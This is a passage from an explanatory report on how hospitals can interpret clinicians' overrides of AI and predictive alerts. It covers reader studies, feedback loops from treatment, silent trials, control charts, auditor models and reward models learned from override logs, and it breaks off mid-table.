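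At least one research team probably had some of the data needed to judge overrides. It tested an algorithm that looks for a weak heart in electrocardiograms. The test involved 358 clinicians, and the team sent weekly emails to those who had taken no action after a positive result, so someone must have tracked who had not acted. Counting those clinicians and reviewing their reasons would have shown whether they were missing sick patients or sparing healthy ones an unnecessary scan.

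The gap matters because average outcomes alone don't show why a trial turned out as it did. If an AI tool has no effect, its advice may have been useless, or clinicians may have rejected good advice, and these problems need different remedies.

### Four results in a study of ear images

Reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose stored cases with known answers, give much more complete results. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors and ten residents at a South Korean hospital diagnosed 100 endoscopic images of the eardrum as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again, in a new order and with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI's diagnosis was correct for 95 of the 100 images.

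In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's original diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctor switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 379 of the final diagnoses were correct. In the other 104, the doctor rejected the AI's diagnosis and was correct 33 times. These counts almost fill the table of right and wrong advice:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor accepted its diagnosis** | 379 correct acceptances | 16 wrong acceptances |
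| **Doctor rejected its diagnosis** | 55 to 71 wrong overrides | 33 correct overrides, and up to 16 cases in which both were wrong |

The range arises because there were three possible answers, so a doctor could reject a wrong diagnosis from the AI and choose another wrong one. In 71 readings, the doctor rejected the AI's diagnosis and chose a wrong one. The AI misdiagnosed five images, and 13 doctors read each of them, so 65 readings had wrong advice. Of these, 16 were wrong acceptances and 33 were correct overrides, which leaves at most 16 where the doctor rejected wrong advice but still chose a wrong diagnosis. In at least 55 of the 71 readings, therefore, the doctor wrongly overrode a correct diagnosis.

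The doctors could tell good advice from bad to a considerable extent. When they had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted its diagnosis in 84% to 87% of the cases where it was right and 25% to 33% of those where it was wrong. Yet fewer than a third of their overrides led to a correct diagnosis, because the AI was so seldom wrong. If nearly all the advice is right, even a discerning doctor will reject more right advice than wrong advice, so the share of overrides that are correct depends on the software as well as the doctor.

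More experienced doctors were correct more often when they overrode the software. Professors rejected 34% of the diagnoses they had originally disagreed with and were correct in 11 of 26 cases. Junior residents rejected 20% and were correct in 8 of 48. If a hospital pooled these overrides, it could not see that a professor's rejection was better evidence of a fault in the software. However, there were only three professors, so one person could account for much of the difference.

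The study also shows that a doctor's change of mind may have nothing to do with the AI. In another 33 readings, the doctor had originally made the right diagnosis, the AI agreed, and the doctor then chose a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same image twice. These readings are not among the 499, but a hospital's log would record them as overrides, because it would contain the AI's diagnosis and the doctor's final one but not the doctor's original diagnosis from three months earlier.

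Similarly, the 16 wrong acceptances can't all be attributed to the AI, because some of those doctors may have been wrong to begin with. In 13 readings, the original diagnosis was right, the AI's was wrong and the doctor's final diagnosis was wrong. The AI therefore led doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis at most 13 times.

### Why a reader study cannot stand for practice

The table depends on having a known answer for every image. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two ear specialists had independently agreed, and they did not record how many they discarded. Overrides would have been hardest to judge on the discarded images, but clinicians still have to diagnose patients with images like these.

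The researchers also left out completely normal ears, which are common in practice. A doctor's most useful override may be to reject a false diagnosis in a healthy patient, and the study offered few chances to do that. The images came from the same hospital as those used to train the AI, so its 95% accuracy might not hold elsewhere. At a clinic where the AI made more mistakes, doctors with the same habits would accept more wrong diagnoses and also correctly override more of them.

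The task differed from looking after a patient. The doctors saw one still image and took a median of three seconds over it. They could not respond to doubtful advice in sensible ways such as cleaning the ear and looking again, asking about hearing loss or waiting a week. They also had no patients waiting and no responsibility for the result. These conditions could make doctors either more or less willing to follow the AI, and the study cannot show which.

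Every doctor worked without AI first and with it second. Some of the improvement may have come from three more months of training, particularly among the residents. Having half the doctors start with the AI would have helped separate the two effects.

A hospital could still use a reader study before launch to find out whether its staff recognise the AI's mistakes in clear cases. To learn how often they recognise them in actual patient care, it would have to review a sample of its own cases, including those where the clinician accepted the AI's advice.

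## Estimating model performance from override logs

Reviewers can judge a few hundred alerts one by one, but a hospital wants to know how often its model is right about all its patients. The override rate is easy to calculate from a log, but it equals the share of alerts that were wrong only if clinicians wrongly overrode exactly as many alerts as they wrongly accepted. The log doesn't show whether they did, so if clinicians override 60% of alerts, the share that are wrong may be higher or lower than 60%.

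### From an override rate to an error rate

Suppose a sepsis model monitors 10,000 patients and raises an alert for 1,000 of them. Clinicians accept 400 alerts and override 600. Reviewers then judge a random sample from each group, and the hospital scales up the results.

| | Alerts | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 400 | 80% | 320 | 80 |
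| **Overridden** | 600 | 30% | 180 | 420 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | 500 | 500 |

The positive predictive value is 50%, but the overrides imply 40%. The ten-point gap arises because there were 100 more wrong overrides (180) than wrong acceptances (80). If there had been 180 of each, the overrides would have implied the correct value even though clinicians had made 360 mistakes. The 50% estimate has a margin of error of about six points either way if the reviewers read 100 charts from each group.

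A log of alerts can't give a model's sensitivity because it leaves out the patients who had no alert. Suppose the model's alerts caught 500 sepsis cases and 9,000 patients had no alert. Reviewers read the charts of 200 of those 9,000 and find 2 who had sepsis. That is 1%, which implies about 90 missed cases. The model would then have caught 500 of 590 cases, a sensitivity of 85%. But with only two cases found, the true rate of sepsis among patients without alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts the sensitivity between roughly 61% and 98%.

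If the reviewers read 2,000 charts and found 20 missed cases, the range would narrow to between 78% and 90%, but at ten minutes a chart this would take more than 300 hours. They could save time by drawing more of the charts from patients who scored just below the alert threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The hospital can do this only if it logs the scores of patients without alerts.

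This step is needed even when the model alerts often, because it can still miss many patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test in which an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model alerted on 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Reviewing a random sample of accepted alerts, overridden alerts and cases without alerts requires trained reviewers and charts with enough information to judge whether the model was right. Reviewers can often tell from a chart whether a patient had sepsis when the alert appeared. But if the model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor treats the patient, reviewers can't tell from the chart what would have happened without the treatment.

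### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. Clinicians who see the warning give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall dangerously low. Anyone who later compares the prediction with the outcome will count the alert as false.

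Suppose the model raises 100 such alerts, and half of the patients would have developed low blood pressure if nobody had acted. Clinicians accept 60 alerts and treat those patients, and the treatment prevents two thirds of the episodes that would have occurred.

| | Patients | Would have had low blood pressure untreated | Had low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted and treated** | 60 | 39 | 13 |
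| **Overridden and not treated** | 40 | 11 | 11 |
| **Total** | 100 | 50 | 24 |

The hospital can observe only the last column, so the alert's positive predictive value appears to be 24% when it is actually 50%. The 26-point difference comes from the 26 episodes that the alert helped to prevent.

The outcomes also make the clinicians' good decisions look poor. Of the patients they treated, 65% would have developed low blood pressure without treatment, compared with 28% of those they left untreated. But because treatment prevented many of these cases, only 22% of the accepted alerts appear correct from the outcomes, compared with 28% of the overridden ones. A manager who didn't allow for treatment might conclude that clinicians were accepting the wrong alerts.

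*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) gave an early warning of this problem. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published early-warning model and simulated extra treatment for patients with alerts, varying how often clinicians treated and how often the treatment worked. As both rates approached 100%, the model's area under the curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model itself never changed. At that extreme, the model appears to rank patients backwards, because treatment has rescued almost everybody with a high score. No hospital gets close to those rates, but the error is in the same direction at ordinary rates of treatment.

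The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when a hospital counts patients as septic only if they received cultures and antibiotics. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more harmful case, also hypothetical. A model predicts survival on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, and the hospital does not offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of surviving. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. Their deaths make the prediction look accurate, although some of them might have lived with the treatment.

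*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can stay accurate after launch and still harm patients, and that a model that ranks patients less accurately after launch may be helping them. A hospital therefore can't use a change in accuracy alone to judge whether its model helps. It also has to know how clinicians respond to the predictions, and whether their responses make the predicted outcome more or less likely.

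### Overridden patients and missing outcomes

Looking only at overridden alerts avoids outcomes altered by treatment but introduces a different bias. Clinicians overrode the alerts of patients who looked well, so the untreated group is healthier than the patients with alerts as a whole. In the example, 11 of the 40 overridden patients developed low blood pressure, a positive predictive value of 28%, which is hardly a better estimate than the 24% for all patients.

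Outcomes can also be missing. Patients move to other hospitals, and clinicians seldom order a test to confirm a diagnosis they have dismissed. Suppose that in the sepsis example the hospital had no reviewers and relied on test results. Every patient with an accepted alert had the tests, but only 200 of the 600 with overridden alerts did, and 90 of those 200 had sepsis. If the analyst assumes that sepsis was as common among the 400 untested patients as among the 200 tested ones, the positive predictive value is 59%. That is probably too high, because clinicians tend to test the patients who worry them most. Without that assumption, the value could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the untested patients had sepsis, to 81%, if all did.

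### Retraining on altered outcomes

Developers retrain models on recent patients to keep up with changes in medicine, but those patients' outcomes include the effects of the old model. In the low-blood-pressure example, a retrained model would estimate these patients' risk at 24%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new model stops alerting on them. Clinicians then stop giving the early treatment, and the risk returns to 50%. Retraining makes the ECMO model worse by raising its risk estimates. After a few years in which no transplant patient received the machine, a retrained version predicts that no transplant patient will survive.

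*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's predictions can affect later data. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision changes the patient's outcome, and the altered outcome enters the training data. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions influence which data are collected, for example when only patients whose alerts were accepted get a test.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated how much using a model harms models trained afterwards by simulating their use on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured specificity, which falls as false alarms increase. After one round of retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often clinicians followed the advice and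 how well the treatment worked. Specificity fell by between 8% and 15% for a mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use, so launching one model can spoil a hospital's data for another.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation, and they conclude that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. An audit log would provide this record, and a developer could use it to identify which patients had an alert displayed before their treatment began.

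The damage may not show in the usual performance figures. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study in which repeated updates raised the false-positive rate while the area under the curve looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone, perhaps because the older records include patients whose care no model had influenced. But the review also cites a simulation in which retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones during the COVID-19 pandemic, so avoiding retraining altogether is not a safe alternative.

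### Silent mode

A model running in silent mode can't change anyone's treatment because its output is hidden. In the low-blood-pressure example, a silent run would have shown that 50 of the 100 alerts were correct. That figure would still reflect ordinary care, since clinicians treat some patients without an alert. A hospital usually wants to know how many alerts are correct under ordinary care, because the alert is useful only for patients whom clinicians would otherwise have treated too late.

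Silent mode requires the live data feed and enough time for outcomes to appear. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters, which saves time but assumes that the correlation holds. Using silent-mode results to predict performance after launch also assumes that patients and care will stay the same.

In a silent run, clinicians don't see the model's alerts, so there are no overrides to analyze. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists what a silent run can test, including accuracy on new cases, technical reliability and speed, but notes that such a run cannot directly establish savings in workload or reporting time. After launch, a hospital can run a new version silently alongside the old one, but the old version's alerts will already have changed the outcomes used to judge the new one.

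Hospitals run these tests in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent evaluation. It also reports that no formal guidelines exist. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that the trials used vastly different measures. A vendor's statement that its model passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of how the trial was run and what it measured.

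### Withholding alerts at random

After launch, a hospital can still collect outcomes unaffected by the model if it hides the alerts for randomly chosen patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires such patients. A risk score fitted to the other patients estimates the risk that remains after their doctors have seen an earlier score.

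Random selection makes patients with hidden alerts similar on average to those with visible ones, including in ways that nobody recorded. Comparing the two groups also measures the alert's benefit. In the example, low blood pressure would occur in 50% of patients with hidden alerts and 24% of those with visible ones. This result is especially useful to a hospital, which cannot get it from the override log or a silent run.

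Hiding alerts means that some patients go without a warning that might have helped them. If the hospital hid 100 out of 1,000 alerts, it could estimate the positive predictive value to within about ten percentage points. But if the alert were as effective as the one in the example, 26 preventable episodes of low blood pressure would occur. Ansari and colleagues compare the method to a perpetual randomised trial and say that the ethical objection grows once the tool is part of standard care.

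The objection is weaker at launch, when nobody knows whether the alert helps and the hospital may be introducing it gradually anyway. A hospital could also hide only alerts with scores just above the threshold, where the benefit is probably smallest, but it would then learn nothing about patients with high scores.

Hiding alerts for individual patients also assumes that clinicians treat those patients as they would have before the software arrived. Clinicians may instead take the absence of an alert as reassurance, as seems to have happened when Jabbour and colleagues withheld wrong predictions in their experiment. Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids this problem. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

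### Weighting and other causal methods

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate a model's performance correctly from ordinary records. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients with low-blood-pressure alerts had a high lactate. Clinicians treated 45 of those 50, but 15 of the 50 with a normal lactate. Among the untreated patients, low blood pressure developed in 4 of the 5 with a high lactate and 7 of the 35 with a normal one.

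Inverse probability weighting counts each untreated patient as many times as needed to represent the whole group. One in ten patients with a high lactate went untreated, so each of those untreated patients counts ten times, and their 4 episodes become 40. Each untreated patient with a normal lactate counts 1.43 times, so their 7 episodes become 10. This gives the correct total of 50 episodes among 100 patients.

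This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that lactate was the only relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. If clinicians left those five patients untreated because they looked well at the bedside, and nobody recorded it, the estimate will be too low. The second is that clinicians left some patients of every kind untreated. With only five untreated patients in the high-lactate group, one episode more or fewer would move the estimate by ten points, and with none there would be no estimate. Clinicians leave fewer high-risk patients untreated when they trust an alert, so the method is less reliable for models they trust more.

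Lenert and colleagues proposed including the clinician's intervention in the model. Ansari and colleagues object that this can make the predictions worse. In ordinary records, treated patients are sicker, so a model may learn that treatment raises risk and then predict even more episodes among patients whom treatment has protected.

Ansari and colleagues instead correct the observed figure for the effect of the alert:

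$$\text{PPV}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

*P(D | A)* is the share of patients with alerts who later had the outcome, and *P(A)* is the share of all patients who had an alert. *CE(M)* is the change the model caused in the outcome rate among all patients, which is negative if the model prevented cases. If the 100 alerts came from 1,000 patients, *P(A)* is 0.1 and the 26 prevented episodes make *CE(M)* −0.026. The corrected value is 0.24 + 0.26, or 50%.

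The analyst must estimate *CE(M)* from how many more patients received the treatment after launch and how well the treatment works. An error in the estimate of how well it works leads to an error in the corrected value. If the analyst believed that the treatment had prevented 18 episodes instead of 26, the corrected value would be 42%. The error is smaller when the alert changes who gets treated but not how many. For example, an alert can't increase the number of patients in a full intensive care unit, so a mistake about the benefit of intensive care would hardly affect the result.

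The method gave accurate results in simulations of a million patients, but Ansari and colleagues have not tested it in a hospital. It covers models that make one prediction per patient and influence clinicians only through alerts, so it does not cover the San Diego sepsis model, which recalculates its score every hour.

### Control charts

Even though an override rate doesn't measure accuracy, a change in the rate can show that something needs investigating. A control chart plots the rate each month between two limits, and a point outside them is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual limits are

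$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

where *p̄* is the long-run override rate and *n* is the number of alerts that month. With a long-run rate of 60% and 250 alerts a month, the limits are 51% and 69%. For a small clinic with 40 alerts, they are 37% and 83%, so only a drastic change would stand out. The formula treats every alert as independent. If one nurse answers a third of them, the rate will vary more than the formula allows, and the chart will give false signals.

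A hospital should keep separate charts for each site, user group and model version, because opposite changes can cancel out in a combined rate. If overrides rise from 60% to 80% at one site and fall from 60% to 40% at another of the same size, the overall rate stays at 60%. More charts also produce more false signals. With 40 charts and 12 points a year on each, chance alone would put about one of the 480 points outside the limits each year.

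| Change | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at every site on the same day | New model version or lower threshold | A sample of alerts from before and after |
| Jump at one site | New laboratory equipment, a new local protocol, new staff | Input values and local rules |
| Jump in one user group | Alerts now reach people who cannot act on them | Who receives the alert |
| Gradual fall | Better advice or growing over-reliance | The share of accepted alerts that were wrong |
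| Sudden fall | Overriding now takes more clicks, or the software has stopped recording some overrides | Unanswered alerts |

Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds of override. Those caused by lack of time, an institutional rule or a clinician's lack of skill have nothing to do with the quality of the advice, so they can become more common while the model stays the same.

Clinicians can make more mistakes even as the override rate falls. Suppose that overrides in the sepsis example drop from 600 to 400 per 1,000 alerts, while half of the alerts are still correct. Reviewers find that 65% of the 600 accepted alerts were correct, down from 80%. Wrong acceptances have risen from 80 to 210, while wrong overrides have fallen only from 180 to 110, so clinicians make 320 mistakes instead of 260. The override chart alone would suggest an improvement, but reviewing a small monthly sample of accepted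 alerts would reveal the problem. The chart also would not show if the model had stopped detecting some septic patients, so the hospital should plot the number of alerts as well.

Hospitals can chart outcomes in a similar way. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small differences between predicted and observed risk until the total crosses a limit. This detects a slow drift sooner than a chart that treats each month separately. They monitor only untreated patients because treatment can change outcomes. They show that this works if either clinicians' decisions depend only on the score and other recorded information, or any unrecorded differences between untreated patients and the rest stay constant over time.

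Under the second condition, a chart can show a change correctly even if it gets the level wrong. Suppose that 30% of untreated patients with a given score deteriorate one year and 45% the next. If clinicians select the healthier patients to leave untreated in the same way both years, the risk for all patients with that score has risen by 15 points, although neither percentage is that group's true risk. But if clinicians began to trust the alert and left only the healthiest untreated, the percentage could fall without any change in the model. The condition may well fail in practice, because Feng and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians' willingness to engage with TREWS, another sepsis alert, depended on their earlier experience with it.

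They tried the chart on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart signalled a problem with a fixed version of the calculator, while a version they continually retrained stayed calibrated. They warn against using the same patients for retraining and monitoring, because that violates the chart's statistical assumptions.

### Monitoring deployed models

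Most monitoring is much cruder than this. The 2025 position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and calls for statistical tests that need few confirmed outcomes.

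Hospitals also have to decide which measure to monitor. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) ran six years of data through a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model's area under the curve averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022. A hospital that used the model to plan beds would have missed this if it looked only at the six-year average of the area under the curve. For models that influence treatment, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that the choice of measure also determines which assumptions the hospital has to make, and whether ordinary records are enough or it has to intervene, for example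 by withholding alerts.

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating a model if its area under the curve falls by more than 5% or if its calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious, moves by more than 20%. They propose retraining it if an index of change in the input data exceeds 0.2. A yellow alert would mean investigating the model, an orange one recalibrating it and a red one returning to the previous version. They have not tested these thresholds, and they advise hospitals to set their own.

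A successful alert could easily set off the first two triggers, since effective treatment lowers the model's apparent accuracy. If the hospital then recalibrated on the altered outcomes, it would lower the scores of the patients who benefit most. Al-Horani and Tadesse include a human review before any action, and the reviewers would need to ask whether treatment explains the drop. The index of input data is less prone to this problem because it doesn't use outcomes.

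Hospitals can also look for doubtful predictions as they happen. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes EMM, a method that signals when confidence in a radiology model's output is low. Because EMM works in real time, hospitals do not have to wait for an outcome that treatment may alter. Low confidence does not always mean an error, though, so they would still need to check how often both flagged and unflagged results are wrong.

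### A fall in overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello et al., 2025) reports override rates for AI diagnoses, although no clinician accepted or overrode anything in the study. A scoring method based on confidence and transparency reduced the reported rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. Yu and colleagues suggest that greater transparency and better-calibrated confidence can substantially reduce overrides.

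One study used the records of 6,689 patients with cardiovascular disease who stayed at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Qwen 2.5, a language model, produced a diagnosis for each patient and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then combined the model's confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the recorded one, and a length score that favoured diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. If the total fell below a threshold, the study counted the diagnosis as overridden.

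For a diagnosis that the model rated as highly transparent, the study gave confidence a weight of 0.5, similarity 0.3 and length 0.2, and set the threshold for acceptance at 0.55. If such a diagnosis had a confidence score of 0.8, a similarity of 0.2 and a suitable length, its total would be 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.66. The study would count it as accepted even though it bears little resemblance to the documented diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.70, the same diagnosis would count as overridden.

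Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in overrides to repeated adjustments of the weights and thresholds and to refinements of the model. They say they penalised false acceptances more heavily than overrides when choosing the thresholds. However, they do not report how many accepted or overridden diagnoses were correct before or after the changes, so the study can't show whether correctness improved. A lower threshold would have reduced the override rate even if every diagnosis had stayed the same.

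The links between overrides and both confidence and transparency are also largely built into the formula, which uses confidence as one of its main inputs and the transparency rating to set the threshold. It "overrode" 99.3% of diagnoses with a confidence of 70–79% and 1.7% of those with 90–99%, but these percentages can't show how doctors would respond to a confident or well-explained diagnosis. Some of the counts are inconsistent. The text gives 390 overrides among the 2,298 most confident diagnoses (17%), but the study's total allows for only about 40.

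A hospital could not use the formula at the bedside as it stands, because the similarity score requires the documented diagnosis, which the software is supposed to help find. Yu and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and plan to compare its results with the decisions of practising physicians. To learn whether patients would be safer, they would also need a reference standard for each diagnosis and have to count wrong acceptances and wrong overrides before and after the change.

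## Feeding overrides back into the system

Hospitals use override logs both to measure their software and to change it. Staff can rewrite or retire an alert, a second program can hide doubtful predictions, and developers can retrain a model on clinicians' responses. When people review fewer of the overrides, the software is more likely to treat an override of good advice as evidence that the advice was wrong.

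### Revising alerts by hand

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which clinicians earned points and trophies for reviewing the center's alerts. There were 419 alerts, which together fired 488,425 times a week.

To decide where to start, the team gave each group of related alerts a burden score, the number of firings plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians overrode. The influenza vaccination alerts had 39,740 firings and 6,681 such overrides, for a score of 106,550. An alert about bronchiolitis in children scored 4,398. The score shows where alerts take up most of clinicians' time, but a correct warning that they wrongly override scores as high as a useless one. Reviewers therefore worked through ten steps before they changed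 anything for good:

1. Read the alert's logic.
2. Check how often it fires and how often each department and type of user accepts it.
3. Look up earlier changes to it.
4. See it as users do, by reading override comments and a sample of cases and writing to the people who receive it most.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether to keep the alert and how to improve it.
7. Discuss the change with the people it affects.
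8. Build it in a development copy of the software.
9. Test and release it.
10. Monitor the results.

Vanderbilt Health, the medical centre's own news site, describes an alert that promoted a cardiac rehabilitation programme that no longer existed. The only remedy was to remove the alert. Another alert reminded staff about flu shots while the patient was under anaesthesia. The advice was sound but badly timed, and a team that looked only at the override rate might have deleted the alert.

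About two dozen clinicians reviewed 84 alerts over two three-month rounds, some spending two hours and others more than 20. By the end, weekly firings had fallen by more than 70,000, or about 15%. Clinicians had fewer alerts to deal with, but the drop doesn't show that patients were safer, because removing a useful alert lowers the count as much as removing a useless one. The same caution applies to a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut interruptive drug-interaction alerts by 40%, according to the review *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*. The hospital hid some alerts and used patients' data to filter others.

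This work is still needed when an alert has been carefully reviewed before launch. Clinicians dismissed the alert in *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* 91% of the time, even though it had gone through a phased process with several committees. The hospital later found gaps in its testing, monitoring and user involvement.

### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

Software can also hide individual predictions without changing the rest of the alert's output. One approach learns from each prescriber's past responses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible. It could also be dangerous, because a doctor who dismissed every kidney-dose warning would stop seeing them, and reviewers in the outpatient study described earlier judged only 12%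 of such overrides appropriate.

A safer approach is to train a second model, called an auditor, to predict when the first model is wrong or uncertain, using patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' responses. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*. They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt and a Boston hospital. At triage, the first model predicted whether the patient would die or be moved to intensive care, and at discharge, whether they would return within 30 days.

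The clinicians in the study were simulated. Each began with the real triage score or discharge decision and changed it only if the model predicted something worse. They always followed such a prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medications, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and followed it 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the area under the curve, with the best of three auditors in the last column.

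| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt triage | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Boston triage | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Vanderbilt discharge | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Boston discharge | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions was the best policy only for discharge at Vanderbilt. At triage, where the model outperformed the clinicians, the clinicians did better when they saw every prediction. For discharge in Boston, they did best without the model. A hospital therefore has to know whether its model outperforms its staff before it installs an auditor, and it can't learn this from an override log alone.

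Brown and colleagues also asked whether suppression was fair. An auditor might learn that the model performs badly for one group of patients and hide most of its predictions for them, so that only other patients benefit from the software. The team scored unfairness by averaging the gaps between two groups in the share of true cases caught and the false-alarm rate. For example, if clinicians caught 80% of true cases among white patients and 70% among others, with false-alarm rates of 10% and 14%, the score would be 7 percentage points. The team added up the scores for race, age and gender.

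When the model outperformed the clinicians, suppression improved on their accuracy without making their decisions less fair. When the clinicians outperformed the model, their own decisions were either fairer than at least one form of suppression or not significantly different in fairness. These results are mildly reassuring, but the fairness score is a total, so it can hide a gap that widens for one group while another narrows. It also leaves out how often each group had its predictions hidden. The simulated clinicians followed the model more readily for elderly patients, so the simulation's own rules probably affected the age gap.

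A more basic problem is the simulation's assumption that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they would have without AI. This assumption did not hold in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Brown and colleagues recommend a trial that compares full advice, partly suppressed advice and no advice.

### Treating overrides as preferences

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce the preferred kind. Singh and colleagues point out that an override contains a similar comparison, because the clinician saw one recommendation and chose something else. They propose logging each response as

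$$I_t=(s_t,\ r_t,\ \delta_t,\ a_t,\ k,\ c,\ o_{t+\Delta})$$

Here *s* is the patient's condition at time *t*, *r* is the recommendation, *δ* is the response (accept, modify or reject), and *a* is the action taken. *k* is the clinician, and *c* is the contract under which the clinic gets paid. The outcome *o* arrives after a delay of *Δ*, for example as a blood pressure reading 30 days later.

A reward model then learns a score, *R*, for each possible action. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r* depends on the difference between their scores:

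$$P(a'\succ r)=\sigma\bigl(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c)-R(s,r,c)]\bigr),\qquad \beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The clinician's capability in that area of medicine, *κ*, runs from 0 to 1. If *β₀* is 0.5, *β₁* is 2.5, and the better action scores one point more than the other, a clinician with a capability of 0.2 would choose the better action 73% of the time, and one with a capability of 1 would choose it 95% of the time. A more capable clinician's response is therefore better evidence of which action is right and gets more weight in training.

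Modifications are especially informative. If the software recommends 10 milligrams and an experienced doctor prescribes 5, the log shows that the drug was right and the dose too high. A bare rejection would not show whether the problem was the drug or the dose. Singh and colleagues also propose using the type of override, from their five categories, to decide what to update. For example, an override caused by lack of time would not affect the reward model.

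Including the contract is the most questionable part of the design, because the same treatment for the same patient can then score differently depending on how the clinic is paid. A patient's medical need doesn't change with the contract, though Singh and colleagues argue that the right action has both clinical and economic value. A doctor reading the advice would want to know how much of the score was economic.

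Nobody can observe capability directly, so the software estimates it together with the rewards:

1. It holds the reward model fixed and rates each clinician by how well that model predicts their responses.
2. It holds the ratings fixed and refits the reward model, with more weight on capable clinicians.
3. It repeats both steps as the estimates improve.

The procedure is circular because it rates doctors by how well the reward model predicts their decisions. A doctor who correctly disagrees with a mistaken model therefore gets a low rating.

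### When most clinicians override correct advice

Singh and colleagues designed the weights to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which software learns to stop giving correct advice because many clinicians override it when they can't carry it out. In their example, the software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalisation in heart failure. Of 50 primary care clinicians, 35 override the advice and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they are unsure how to start the drug. A system that counted every response equally would learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug.

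The full calculation is more complicated, but treating the weights as votes shows what the remedy requires. The 15 who accept the advice prevail only if each counts more than 35 ÷ 15 = 2.33 times as much as each of the 35 who override it. With the same *β₀* and *β₁* as before, small errors in the capability estimates change the result:

| Capability of the 35 | Capability of the 15 | Votes for referral | Votes for the drug | Advice the system learns |
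|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 | Start the drug |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 43.8 | 41.3 | Refer |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 35.0 | 33.8 | Refer |

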